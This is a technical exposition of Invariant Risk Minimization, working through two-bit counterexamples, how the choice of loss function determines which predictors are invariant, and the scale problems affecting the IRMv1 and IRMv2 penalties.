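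The exact condition rejects f₁ because its predictions differ from the expected labels, but in training f₁ fails by a small margin. A classifier that could correct each value separately would lower the risk by 0.0011 at β = 0.2 and by 0.0066 at β = 0.25, so any approximate version of exact IRM that tolerates an excess risk of 0.007 would accept f₁. At β = 0.9, the same correction would lower the risk by about 0.27.

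### Why more environments do not help

Kamath and colleagues prove that adding a third environment from this family does not rule out a spurious solution, or any other predictor, that the first two allowed. The probability of each combination of bits and label depends on β only through a factor of β or 1 − β. For any fixed predictor, odd or not, the slope that the linear condition sets to zero therefore has the form F + β·G, where F and G depend on the predictor but not on β. If this expression is zero at two different values of β, then F and G are both zero, so it is zero at every β.

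Exact IRM also needs only two environments here, as the count of groupings showed, but its feasible set is smaller.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, enough environments in "linear general position" remove the false solutions. For nonlinear models, they suggested that each environment might remove one degree of freedom from the possible predictors, but they could not prove this. Even the linear result does not apply here, because the two-bit environments are not in general position. With two inputs and a one-dimensional representation, general position requires the gradients of the risk at a false solution to span more than one dimension. At f₁ every gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector (0.625, 0.331), so the gradients all lie on one line in the plane. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that such coincidences have probability zero when the second moments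 of the environments are generic. The two-bit environments are not generic, since they differ in a single number. Real environments that differ mainly in the strength of one correlation would have a similar problem.

More environments can still change which feasible predictor wins. Summed training risk depends on β only through its average over the training environments. f₁ has a risk of 1/4 − w2·b/2, and a·X1 has a risk of (1 − a²)/2, so f₁ wins when the average b is greater than

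a·√(2a² − 1).

At a = 0.8 this is 0.423, which corresponds to an average β below about 0.288. This matches the report by Kamath and colleagues that f₁ has the lowest risk of the four odd solutions for β up to 0.28, and that its mirror image, with negative w2, has the lowest risk when the average exceeds about 0.72. Adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 still leaves f₁ with a lower risk than 0.8·X1.

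Adding a third training environment with β = 0.9 raises the average β to 0.45, and linear exact IRM then selects 0.8·X1. But the added environment changes the selection only by raising the average. With nineteen environments at β = 0.2 and one at β = 0.9, the average is 0.235, and linear exact IRM selects f₁ again, even though the training set includes the environment where f₁ fails badly.

### Predictors that are not odd

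The closed form and its thresholds concern odd predictors, and linear exact IRM does not restrict itself to those. The general predictor on four inputs is

f = w1·X1 + w2·X2 + c + d·X1·X2,

with a constant c and a weight d on the product of the bits. The same calculation as before splits the condition into two equations:

w1² + w2² + c² + d² = a·w1 and 2a·(w1·w2 + c·d) = w2.

Two equations in four unknowns leave a surface of feasible predictors, whereas exact IRM leaves two points. The training risk of a feasible predictor is (1 − a·w1 − b·w2)/2, where b is averaged over the training environments. This risk doesn't depend directly on c and d, but they make more combinations of w1 and w2 feasible.

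To see whether a·X1 is still the best choice, shift a small weight h onto X2. Since c² + d² is at least 2|c·d|, the two equations force w1 to fall by at least h·|1 − 2a²|/a², to first order. The net change in a·w1 + b·w2 is then at most

h·(b − |1/a − 2a|).

If the average b exceeds |1/a − 2a|, the shift lowers the training risk, and linear exact IRM selects something other than a·X1. If not, no feasible predictor is better, because for w2 of either sign the feasible combinations of w1 and w2 form a convex region, and in a convex region this local check is enough. (When b is negative, the same holds with its absolute value.)

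For α = 0.1, the bound is 0.35. Linear exact IRM therefore selects 0.8·X1 only if the average β is between 0.325 and 0.675, a narrower range than odd predictors alone would give. When the average is below about 0.262, f₁ has the lowest risk of all feasible predictors, so it remains the solution for β = 0.2 and 0.25. Between that value and 0.325, the solution is a predictor that is not odd. For example, at an average of 0.28, one solution predicts 0.9 at (+1, +1), 0.745 at (+1, −1), −0.255 at (−1, +1) and −0.9 at (−1, −1). Its average training risk is 0.176, compared with 0.177 for f₁ and 0.18 for the stable predictor.

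Failures also occur over a wider range of α. The bound |1/a − 2a| is below 1 whenever a is between 1/2 and 1, so for every α below 0.25, linear exact IRM uses the spurious bit at some average β. With α = 0.2 and training environments β = 0.1 and 0.2, no odd false solution exists, but a lopsided predictor has an average training risk of 0.3182, lower than the 0.32 for 0.6·X1. The harm is slight in this case, since the lopsided predictor's risk at β = 0.9 is about 0.339.

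Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRM well known, is at this boundary, with α = 0.25. The bound there equals 1, which b cannot exceed, so linear exact IRM selects the stable predictor for every choice of training environments. With any less label noise, the linear restriction would cause it to fail for some choices.

### The classifier class as a set of test functions

A single multiplier and an unrestricted function are two ends of a scale. Let W be any class of classifiers that is closed under addition and scaling, and ask when w is the best member of W in environment e. Add a small amount t of another member v. Under half the squared error, the risk becomes

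½E[(f(X) − Y)²] + t·E[(f(X) − Y)·v(φ(X))] + ½t²·E[v(φ(X))²].

This is smallest at t = 0 exactly when the middle term is zero. So w is optimal within W if and only if

E[(f(X) − Y)·v(φ(X))] = 0 for every v in W.

Each v is a test function that weights the errors of f according to the features, and the weighted errors must average to zero. If W contains every function, v can be 1 at any single value of the features and 0 elsewhere, so the average error must be zero at every value, as exact IRM requires. The scalar class has only one test function, f itself, so errors of opposite sign can cancel.

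This suggests enlarging W a little at a time until the false predictor fails. Use f₁ as the representation and add powers of it.

- **Constant.** This amounts to giving the classifier an intercept. The condition is E[f₁ − Y] = 0, and it holds in every environment because f₁ and Y both average zero. f₁ passes.
- **Square.** The condition is E[(f₁ − Y)·f₁²] = 0. Reversing the label and both bits leaves all the probabilities unchanged, reverses the sign of f₁ − Y and leaves f₁² alone. Positive and negative terms therefore cancel, and f₁ passes again.
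- **Cube.** The condition is E[(f₁ − Y)·f₁³] = 0. Each contribution in the earlier calculation gets an extra factor f₁², which is 0.913 when the bits agree and 0.087 when they disagree. At β = 0.2 the sum is 0.0069 × (0.913 − 0.087) ≈ 0.0057, and at β = 0.25 it is about 0.0150. f₁ fails in both environments.

The cube works because it weights confident predictions more heavily than the linear test does, so the two errors can balance under both weightings only if each is zero.

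That rules out f₁ with itself as the representation, but f₁ or another false predictor might still be optimal on a different representation among classifiers of the form r·z + s·z³. Suppose the representation is odd, with values p at (+1, +1) and q at (+1, −1). If p and q are nonzero and differ in absolute value, suitable r and s produce any odd function of the two bits. The expected label is such a function, so the best classifier in each environment equals it. Because the expected label changes with β, no single classifier is optimal in both environments. If p and q have the same nonzero absolute value, the representation is equivalent to X1, which gives a·X1, or to X2, for which the best classifier changes with β. If exactly one of them is zero, the best classifier must still match the expected label at the other input, which also changes with β. Only the zero predictor and a·X1 are left,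 the same two as under exact IRM.

This argument gives no guarantee for lopsided representations, because they can take four unrelated values and r·z + s·z³ has only two free coefficients. Adding a constant and a square term fixes this. A cubic polynomial can pass through any four points, so on four inputs the class then contains every function and the condition becomes exact IRM. But the number of terms needed grows with the number of distinct inputs, and for images, the class of low-degree polynomials doesn't come close to containing every function of a representation.

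Research on calibration uses the same scale. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on many groups of examples at once, and these groups roughly correspond to the environments here. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) replaces conditioning on the prediction with weight functions that are polynomials in the prediction, and the condition at each degree implies those at lower degrees. In its numbering, the test function f belongs to degree 2 and f³ to degree 4. The degrees therefore provide intermediate conditions between a single multiplier and full calibration, and the two-bit example shows that low-degree conditions can miss an error that is clear at a higher degree.

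Another approach keeps linear test functions but prevents the optimizer from merging features. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang et al., 2024) does this with a method called FAIR, whose representation can only include or exclude each input variable. In each environment, an adversary searches a chosen class, such as linear functions or all functions with finite variance, for a test function of the included variables that correlates with the prediction errors. When the class is all functions with finite variance, the penalty is half the mean squared difference between the prediction and the true conditional mean in that environment.

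f₁ uses both bits, so X1 and X2 become separate test functions, and even the linear class exposes it. At β = 0.2, E[(f₁ − Y)·X1] is about −0.016 and E[(f₁ − Y)·X2] is about +0.031. These cancel only in the proportion 0.625 to 0.331, which is the one combination that linear exact IRM examines. Gu and colleagues show that two environments can be enough for their method, and they attribute this partly to the restriction of the test functions to the variables in use.

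FAIR's penalty has a weight γ, which needs to be large in this example. With half the squared error as the loss and unlimited data, the penalty at the ERM solution is only about 0.001 over the two training environments, while the training risk of 0.8·X1 is about 0.049 higher than that of the ERM solution. FAIR would therefore return the ERM solution for every γ below about 50 and 0.8·X1 above that. FAIR also assumes that individual input variables are worth switching on and off, which is reasonable for a table of measurements but not for the pixels of a photograph.

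## How the loss function decides what is held stable

Exact IRM places no limit on the classifier, so a representation satisfies it when the best prediction at each value of the features is the same in every environment. The loss function determines which prediction is best. Under square and logistic loss, it is the expected label or a fixed transformation of it, so the condition holds exactly when the expected label at each value is the same in every environment. Under other losses, the best prediction can be a different quantity, and a representation can then satisfy the exact condition on unlimited data even though the expected label at a given value changes between environments.

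### Elicited quantities

The theory comes from research on forecasting, where the question is what a forecaster should report if she wants the lowest expected loss. The answer is some feature T of her distribution F for the outcome Y, such as its mean or its median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a loss S consistent for T if

E_F[S(t, Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)]

for every distribution F, every value t of T(F) and every alternative report x. The loss is strictly consistent if only values of T(F) reach the minimum. It then elicits T, and a quantity is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it.

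| Loss | Expected loss of a prediction | Elicited quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Square | E[(x − Y)²] | mean |
| Absolute | E\|x − Y\| | median |
| 0–1 (1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one) | 1 − P(Y = x) | most likely class |
| Log loss (cross-entropy) | E[−log q(Y)], where q lists the predicted class probabilities | all class probabilities |

The prediction is a single number or class in the first three rows and a whole distribution in the last. According to *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021), the literature usually reserves the term "scoring rule" for losses that evaluate a whole distribution. The same paper states that applying an invertible function to the prediction does not affect whether the quantity is elicitable. Logistic loss therefore counts as a loss for the mean, even though the predictor outputs log-odds rather than an expected label.

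In Gneiting's simulation, the choice of loss function changes which of two forecasters scores better. The outcome is a volatile asset price whose median is 0.455 times its mean. One forecaster knows the process and reports the true mean every day, while the other always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster has the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but the higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96), because the median minimizes expected absolute error and she reported the mean.

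In exact IRM, the earlier result about the mean holds for any quantity the loss elicits. If the loss elicits T, being optimal in every environment at once means that T of the label, given φ(X) = z, is the same in all environments where z occurs. The rest of the label's distribution can change. Where T has several values, as with a tie for the most likely class, the environments only need to share one of them.

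The calibration test generalizes to other losses. If w gives the same prediction t at several feature values, then t minimizes the expected loss at each of them, and so also on any mixture of them. A predictor is therefore feasible if and only if, in every training environment, each value t it predicts is the best single prediction for the examples on which it predicts t. For the square loss, this condition is calibration. For 0–1 loss with two classes, it means that predictions of each class are correct at least half the time.

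Requiring a predictor to be right at least half the time is much weaker than requiring it to be calibrated. Calibration is an equality, and in the two-bit family a predictor that uses the spurious bit can't satisfy it at two different values of β. The weaker requirement is an inequality, which such a predictor can satisfy over a wide range of β, and two environments inside that range don't show where it ends.

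### 0–1 loss selects the spurious bit

In the two-bit family at the Colored MNIST values (α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training), a representation φ that keeps both bits is not invariant under square loss, because the expected label at every input changes with β. Under 0–1 loss, only the more likely label matters.

At (+1, −1), for example, the two bits disagree. The label is +1 if X1 is right and X2 wrong, which has weight 0.75·β, and −1 in the opposite case, which has weight 0.25·(1 − β). At β = 0.1 the weights are 0.075 and 0.225, so −1 is the better prediction and is right 75% of the time. At β = 0.2 they are 0.15 and 0.20, and −1 still wins, with 57%. The same calculation at the other inputs gives:

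| Input (X1, X2) | Best label at β = 0.1 | Best label at β = 0.2 | Best label at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 (96%) | +1 (92%) | −1 (75%) |
| (+1, −1) | −1 (75%) | −1 (57%) | +1 (96%) |
| (−1, +1) | +1 (75%) | +1 (57%) | −1 (96%) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 (96%) | −1 (92%) | +1 (75%) |

In both training environments, the best label at every input is X2, so no predictor has a lower error than sign(X2) in either one. This classifier therefore satisfies the exact condition, and exact IRM selects it, with errors of 10% and 20%. The stable rule, sign(X1), also satisfies the condition, but its error is 25%. In an environment with β = 0.9, however, sign(X2) is wrong 90% of the time.

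Here the invariance constraint has no effect, so exact IRM and ERM give the same answer. This failure can occur without any restriction on the classifier, gap between the environments or sampling error. It doesn't contradict the equivalence between simultaneous optimality and a stable mean, because Kamath and colleagues state that equivalence only for square and logistic loss.

Adding a third training environment with β = 0.3 does not stop exact IRM from selecting sign(X2). In that environment the spurious bit is less reliable than the stable one, so the best label at (+1, −1) becomes +1 and the representation that keeps both bits no longer satisfies the invariance constraint. The representation that keeps only X2 still satisfies it, because X2 matches the label 70% of the time there. The average β is 0.2, which is below α, so sign(X2) still has the lowest training error.

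Under 0–1 loss, the constraint rejects sign(X2) only when some training environment has β above 0.5, meaning that color and label are mismatched more often than matched. The training data must therefore already include the reversal that the method is supposed to guard against. A single such environment is enough, however rare it is. With nineteen environments at β = 0.2 and one at β = 0.9, ERM picks sign(X2), which has an average error of 23.5%, while exact IRM rejects it and picks sign(X1).

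One might blame the jump in 0–1 loss, but absolute loss behaves in the same way and has no jump. If Y is +1 with probability p and the prediction ω lies between −1 and +1, the expected absolute error is

p·(1 − ω) + (1 − p)·(1 + ω) = 1 − (2p − 1)·ω.

The expected absolute error is linear in ω between −1 and +1, so its minimum is at +1 if p is above one half and at −1 if p is below. The best prediction is again the more likely label, and exact IRM under absolute loss also selects sign(X2). The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − ωY), equals the absolute error for ω between −1 and +1 and has its minimum in the same place.

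### A published counterpart and its remedy

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives a similar example in an appendix. The paper is about predicting an outcome for people who may react to the prediction by changing their own data. The example is part of an argument for choosing a subset of the measured variables whose relation to the label is stable, instead of learning a representation as IRM does.

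The label Y and the inputs X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1, and each environment has a number e. X1 is 1 with probability e/10. Y is 1 with probability 3/4 if X1 is 1, and with probability 1/4 if X1 is 0. X2 is a copy of Y, flipped with probability e/10. The training environments are e = 1, 2 and 3, and the test environment is e = 8.

Predicting Y from X1 gives 75% accuracy in every environment. Predicting it from X2 gives 90%, 80% and 70% in the three training environments, an average of 80%, but only 20% in the test environment. Given X2 = 1, the probability that Y is 1 falls from 0.79 to 0.68 to 0.61 over the training environments. Because it stays above one half, "predict X2" remains the best rule based on X2 alone, and the representation that keeps only X2 satisfies the invariance condition. In the third environment, as with β = 0.3 above, X2 is less accurate than X1, and the representation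 that keeps both inputs violates the condition. "Predict X2" is still the most accurate rule based on the two inputs on the pooled training data, so exact IRM selects it.

Kühne and colleagues propose replacing 0–1 loss with a loss that is strictly consistent for the mean. X2 then fails because 0.79, 0.68 and 0.61 differ, while X1 still passes. Checking all 15 ways of grouping the four inputs, as in the two-bit family, shows that only the grouping by X1 passes. Even the constant representation fails, because the share of positive labels rises from 30% to 40% over the training environments. Exact IRM with square loss therefore selects the stable rule.

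This remedy is easy to adopt. Hardly anyone trains on 0–1 loss directly, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Someone who only needs a class can train with logistic loss and take the sign of the output. In the two-bit example this gives log 3 · X1, whose sign is right 75% of the time in every environment. So the example is weak evidence against IRM as people run it. But it does count against the general definition, which allows any loss, and against the idea that a decision rule that stays optimal across the training environments must depend on something stable.

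### A stable mean with unstable noise

A loss that elicits the mean can enforce only mean invariance, which requires the expected label given the representation to be the same in every environment. Conditional invariance requires this of the label's whole distribution given the representation. The two are equivalent for a label of ±1, because an expected label of m fixes the probability of +1 at (1 + m)/2. For labels with more than two possible values, mean invariance is weaker, because the distribution can vary across environments while its mean stays the same.

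In Arjovsky and colleagues' Gaussian example, Y is X1 plus noise, and the noise variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Under square loss, the representation that keeps X1 still satisfies the invariance condition.

The predicted mean is still correct in both, so whether this matters depends on how the prediction is used. Suppose someone also wants to know how far off the prediction may be, and measures the errors where σ² is 10. The label falls within 5.2 of the prediction 90% of the time there, but about 76% of the time where σ² is 20 and about 40% where σ² is 100.

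The representation would have failed under a loss that elicits more than the conditional mean. If the classifier outputs a full probability density and the loss is the negative log of the density at the observed label, the best output at X1 = x is a Gaussian with mean x and variance σ². The representation fails because σ² changes with the environment. It also fails under the loss for a single quantile. For example, the 90th percentile of Y given X1 lies 4.05 above X1 in the first environment and 5.73 above it in the second.

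The stricter condition can rule out too much. In this example, no linear representation of the two inputs satisfies it. Keeping both inputs fails because the weights of the best regression depend on σ². Among single linear combinations, only multiples of X1 and the one combination uncorrelated with Y have a stable regression coefficient, and in both cases the remaining variance grows with σ². A constant fails for the same reason. Requiring conditional invariance would therefore mean rejecting the regression on X1, which is the causal one, because of noise that does not affect the predicted mean.

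Losses can disagree in either direction, so square loss is not the weakest choice in every respect. Let Y be X1 plus noise that takes the values −1, 0 and M with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, where M is 1 in the first environment and 5 in the second. The median of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, so X1 passes under absolute loss. It fails under square loss because the mean of Y given X1 is X1 in the first environment and X1 + 1 in the second.

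When labels have several classes, the way the label enters the loss also matters. Suppose three classes are coded as 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is the square loss on the code. The optimal prediction is then the mean code, which is 1 both in an environment where all three classes are equally likely and in one where the middle class never occurs and the others have probability 1/2 each. Under log loss the optimal predictions differ between these environments, because they give the probability of every class. Accordingly, Lopez-Paz claims the reduction to conditional independence only "for the cross-entropy loss and unrestricted classifiers". The reduction fails under square loss with a numerical label, as the Gaussian example shows.

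It might seem natural to close the gap by adding a loss for the variance, but no such loss exists. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists variance among the quantities that are not elicitable in general, and the reason is short. A label that is always 0 and a label that is always 2 both have variance zero. If reporting zero minimized the expected loss for each of them, it would also minimize the expected loss for an equal mixture of the two, whose variance is 1. (The mode is on the same list. It is elicitable for a finite set of classes, through 0–1 loss, but not for numerical labels in general.)

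Eliciting two quantities together avoids this problem. If the classifier outputs two numbers, u and v, and the loss is (u − Y)² + (v − Y²)², the best outputs are the mean of Y and the mean of Y², which together determine the variance of Y. The same classifier can then be optimal in every environment only if both the mean and the variance are stable, and X1 fails this requirement in the Gaussian example.

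### Losses that elicit the mean can still select different predictors

Many losses besides the square loss elicit the mean. Under weak regularity conditions, Gneiting reports, a loss is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form

S(x, y) = G(y) − G(x) − G′(x)·(y − x)

for some convex function G. Choosing G(t) = t² gives the square loss. If m is the expected label, the excess expected loss of predicting x is G(m) − G(x) − G′(x)·(m − x), which is the height of the curve G above one of its tangent lines. For strictly convex G it is zero only at x = m.

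All these losses therefore have the same feasible predictors under exact IRM, namely those that are calibrated in every training environment. But exact IRM then selects the one with the lowest training risk, and here the losses can differ. For a calibrated predictor f, the last term of S averages to zero, and the risk becomes

E[G(Y)] − E[G(f(X))].

The first part is the same for every predictor. The second favors predictions that are more spread out, and G determines how much it favors a few confident predictions over many moderate ones.

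For example, take a label of ±1 and two features whose relation to it is stable. Feature A is always present and is right 75% of the time. Feature B is blank on 72% of the examples, and on the other 28% it is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that A and B err on the same examples more often in some environments than in others, so that a representation that keeps both is not feasible. The calibrated predictor based on A outputs ±0.5, and the one based on B outputs 0 or ±0.9. Their training risks are:

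| Loss | Predictor from A | Predictor from B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Log loss | 0.562 | 0.555 |

Of these two predictors, A has lower square loss and B has lower log loss, with the same data and the same feasible set. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* cites Patton's general result that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on the choice among strictly consistent losses, even with unlimited data. In the two-bit family, the ranking cannot depend on the loss in this way, because the only alternative to the stable predictor is the zero predictor, whose output is constant.

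### Logistic loss with linear classifiers

With linear classifiers, the elicited quantity no longer settles which predictors are feasible. Square and logistic loss both elicit the mean, but linear exact IRM only tests whether the errors of f cancel when f itself weights them, and the two losses measure errors on different scales. Write s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the function that turns a log-odds into a probability. The condition under logistic loss is

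E[f(X)·(s(f(X)) − P(Y = +1 | X))] = 0

in every training environment. Under square loss, f is the predicted mean and the error is its distance from the expected label. Here f is a log-odds and the error is a difference in probability.

Kamath and colleagues found a false solution for this condition too, at α = 0.05 with training environments β = 0.1 and 0.2. The stable predictor outputs ±log 19, or ±2.944. The false one outputs 4.985 when both bits are +1 and 0.904 when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, with opposite signs when both bits flip. The risks under logistic loss are:

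| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.442 |
| Exact IRM, 2.944·X1 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| False solution | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.522 |
| Zero | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

As under square loss, the false solution does better than the stable predictor in training and worse than ERM in the distant environment, but makes the same decisions as X1. When β = 0.9 and both bits are +1, it gives the label +1 a probability of 99.3%, but the true probability is 68%.

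To see where such solutions exist, let u and v be the outputs of an odd predictor at (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), and let K = (1 − α)/α. The condition is again linear in β, so it is enough to set β to 0 and to 1, which gives

K·u·s(−u) = v·s(v) and K·v·s(−v) = u·s(u).

The stable predictor, u = v = log K, always solves both. For a second solution close to it, put u = log K + δ and v = log K − δ and keep only the terms of first order in δ. Both equations then reduce to

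δ·(2 − (1 − 2α)·log K) = 0,

so the false solutions branch off from the stable one where (1 − 2α)·log((1 − α)/α) = 2. This happens at α ≈ 0.083. Kamath and colleagues report a cutoff of 0.077, which is slightly too low. At α = 0.08, for instance, u ≈ 3.00 and v ≈ 1.885 solve both equations, next to the stable value of 2.44.

Under square loss, the corresponding cutoff is about 0.146. At α = 0.1, linear exact IRM with square loss selects a predictor that does worse than ERM, but logistic loss therefore has no odd false solution. Although the two losses are interchangeable under exact IRM, the choice between them determines whether this counterexample exists.

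Both cutoffs apply only to odd predictors. Under square loss, lopsided predictors extend the failure up to α = 0.25, and some of them lie arbitrarily close to the stable predictor. Under logistic loss, a second-order expansion of the two conditions and the risk around the stable predictor shows that, away from the branching point, every other nearby feasible predictor has a higher training risk than the stable one, whatever the value of β. The expansion does not cover lopsided predictors further away, so it does not prove that logistic loss avoids the failure for every α above 0.083.

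## Scale: rescaling, bounded classifiers and minimizers at infinity

A predictor f = w∘φ does not determine the scale of its features, because a network can double φ and halve w without changing any prediction. Scale causes three unrelated problems for IRM. It distorts the gradient penalty of IRMv1. It weakens the exact condition if the classifier's size is bounded. Under logistic loss, the best classifier can lie at infinity, in which case no classifier meets the condition as written.

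### Rescaling the features

If the class of classifiers is closed under scaling, a linear classifier w is optimal on the features φ exactly when w/γ is optimal on the rescaled features γφ. Exact IRM and linear exact IRM therefore don't depend on γ.

Replacing φ with γφ and w with w/γ leaves the predictor w·φ unchanged but multiplies the slope of the risk with respect to w by γ. Under half the squared error, this slope is E[φ·(w·φ − Y)] in each environment. With the ERM predictor of the Colored MNIST version of the two-bit family (α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training) as the feature and w = 1, the slope is −0.042 in one environment and +0.042 in the other. The penalty is the squared slope, so it is 0.0018 in each. Rescaling with γ = 0.01 reduces it to 0.00000018 without changing the predictor. If training adjusts both φ and w, it can therefore make the penalty negligible while still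 using the spurious bit.

Arjovsky and colleagues saw this problem and fixed w at 1. That is enough with a single feature, because the scale of φ is then the scale of the predictions, which the risk controls. The problem returns with several features. In their Gaussian example, let φ be (X1, c·X2) and w be (1, 0), so that the predictor is X1 for every c. If c is not zero, the representation still contains X2, and a classifier that used X2 would do far better in training, so w is not optimal.

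The table gives three measures of how far w is from optimal in the environment with σ² = 10. The best classifier in that environment is wₑ, and G = E[φφᵀ] is the Gramian matrix, whose entries are the average products of pairs of features.

| c | Distance ‖w − wₑ‖² | Squared gradient ‖G(w − wₑ)‖² | Excess squared error ‖G^½(w − wₑ)‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 | 9.09 |
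| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 | 9.09 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 | 9.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared gradient falls smoothly to zero only because it depends on the units of X2. The cost of ignoring X2 is 9.09 at c = 1 and still 9.09 at c = 0.01, where the penalty has almost disappeared. (Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that the distance in the second column vanishes as c grows. It actually levels off at about 0.83, because the best weight on X1 stays at 0.09 however large c is.)

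### Small penalties for non-invariant representations

If the inner problem is convex, a penalty of exactly zero means that the classifier is optimal, as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* notes. A small penalty guarantees much less. The same paper's Gaussian counterexample, in which the predictor is invariant on nearly all the training data and matches ERM elsewhere, depends on this gap. The representation always shows the stable features, but it shows the spurious ones only outside certain regions around the environments' centers. With d spurious features and a number k > 1 that sets the size of the regions, the probability of landing outside is at most

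p = exp(−d·min{k − 1, (k − 1)²}/8),

and the IRMv1 penalty is at most of order p². For d = 100 and k = 2, p is about 4 in a million and p² about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

In *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021) traced both this counterexample and the trouble with the Gaussian example to the Gramian matrix G of the features. In both cases G is ill-conditioned: its largest eigenvalue is enormous compared with its smallest. The features are then very small along some direction, so an error in that direction adds little to the squared gradient.

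They proposed the last column of the table, ‖G^½(w − wₑ)‖², as the penalty. Under squared error without the factor of one half, it equals the excess risk of w in environment e, so it doesn't change when φ and w are rescaled. The squared gradient lies between λ_min and λ_max times this quantity, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. One of their two methods keeps the IRMv1 penalty but divides its weight by the sum of λ_min and a constant. The other, IRMv2, uses the new penalty directly. The risk of w is the best achievable risk plus the penalty, so for a fixed φ, the pooled least-squares classifier minimizes the IRMv2 objective whatever the penalty weight λ.

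IRMv2 removes the dependence on units, but it has other problems. In the Gaussian example, its objective is the same for every nonzero c and jumps at c = 0, so the gradient in c is zero and gradient descent does not learn to drop X2. The penalty is also very small for the regression it should rule out. With σ² = 10 and 20, the pooled regression on both inputs has a summed squared error of 1.875 and a summed penalty of 0.0135, while the regression on X1 has a summed error of 30 and no penalty. The regression on X1 has the lower objective only if λ is above about 2,080.

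It is also unclear whether the new penalty rejects the high-dimensional counterexample. Khezeli and colleagues showed that G is ill-conditioned there, but they did not show that their penalty stays large. The excess risk comes only from the rare examples on which the representation shows the spurious features, so it should shrink roughly in proportion to p. This is much better than p², but with p at 4 in a million it is still very small.

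Their guarantee covers the exact condition with linear representations and square loss. If there are more training environments than spurious features, and the environments are not degenerate, every feasible predictor either ignores the spurious features or is zero. In experiments on three synthetic problems, only IRMv2 beat random guessing on the second, which imitates the cows and camels example, and only IRMv1 did so on the third.

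All these counterexamples are about the surrogate, and they do not touch exact IRM or linear exact IRM, which have no penalty.

### A bounded classifier turns the equation into an inequality

The exact condition is unaffected by rescaling only because the class of classifiers is closed under scaling. Suppose instead that the classifier is a single multiplier w with |w| ≤ 1, a limit that might come from weight clipping or a norm constraint.

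Under square loss, linear exact IRM requires the best multiplier for f, cₑ = E[f(X)·Y] / E[f(X)²], to be 1 in every training environment. With the limit, w = 1 is the best allowed multiplier whenever cₑ is 1 or more, because the better multipliers are out of reach. The condition is now only

E[f(X)²] ≤ E[f(X)·Y] in every training environment.

Any predictor f with E[f(X)·Y] above zero in every training environment can be scaled down until every cₑ is at least 1, because multiplying f by a factor s between 0 and 1 divides every cₑ by s.

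For the ERM predictor at α = 0.25, the best multipliers are 1.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.92 at β = 0.2. Multiply the predictor by 0.92. The best multipliers for the result are 1.16 and 1, so w = 1 is optimal in both environments among multipliers between −1 and 1. The shrunken predictor is feasible, and its summed training risk is 0.44, against 0.75 for 0.5·X1. It is not quite the best feasible predictor, which comes from minimizing the summed risk under the two inequalities, but there is hardly any difference:

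| Predictor | At (+1, +1) | At (+1, −1) | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| 0.92 times ERM | 0.820 | −0.284 | 0.172 | 0.267 | 0.936 |
| Best with a bounded multiplier | 0.823 | −0.271 | 0.172 | 0.267 | 0.927 |
| 0.5·X1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The first three predictors have the same sign as the spurious bit on every input, so at β = 0.9 they misclassify 90% of the time. Without the limit, linear exact IRM selects 0.5·X1 here.

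The result is not specific to α = 0.25. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, as before. The stable predictor a·X1 meets every inequality with equality. Lowering the weight on X1 by a small amount δ raises the risk by only ½δ², since a was the best weight, but it opens a gap of about a·δ in every inequality. That gap leaves room for a small weight h on X2, which lowers the risk by about h·b·(1 − a²), with b averaged over the training environments. (If the average b is negative, h should be negative too.) The decrease is proportional to h and the increase to δ², so small enough changes reduce the risk overall unless the average b is zero. With a bounded multiplier, the stable predictor is therefore the solution in this family only when the average β is exactly one half, and in that case ERM also selects it.

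Raising the limit does not help. With |w| ≤ 100, the network can divide φ by 100 and put w at the new limit. Fixing the size of φ would help, for instance by requiring its mean square over the pooled training data to be 1. A generous limit on w would then never bind. A training environment in which the spurious bit is reversed would also rule out the shrunken ERM predictor, because the predictor's correlation with the label is negative for β above about 0.62.

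IRMv1 avoids this failure because it penalizes slopes of either sign at w = 1, including the slope in the environment where a larger multiplier would lower the risk. The counterexample applies to the exact condition with a bounded class. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) makes a related, more general criticism. It describes IRM's condition as a set of small changes to the classifier that must not change the risk to first order, and argues that the link to invariance breaks easily when those changes are restricted. A bounded class restricts them at its edge, where the classifier can change in only one direction.

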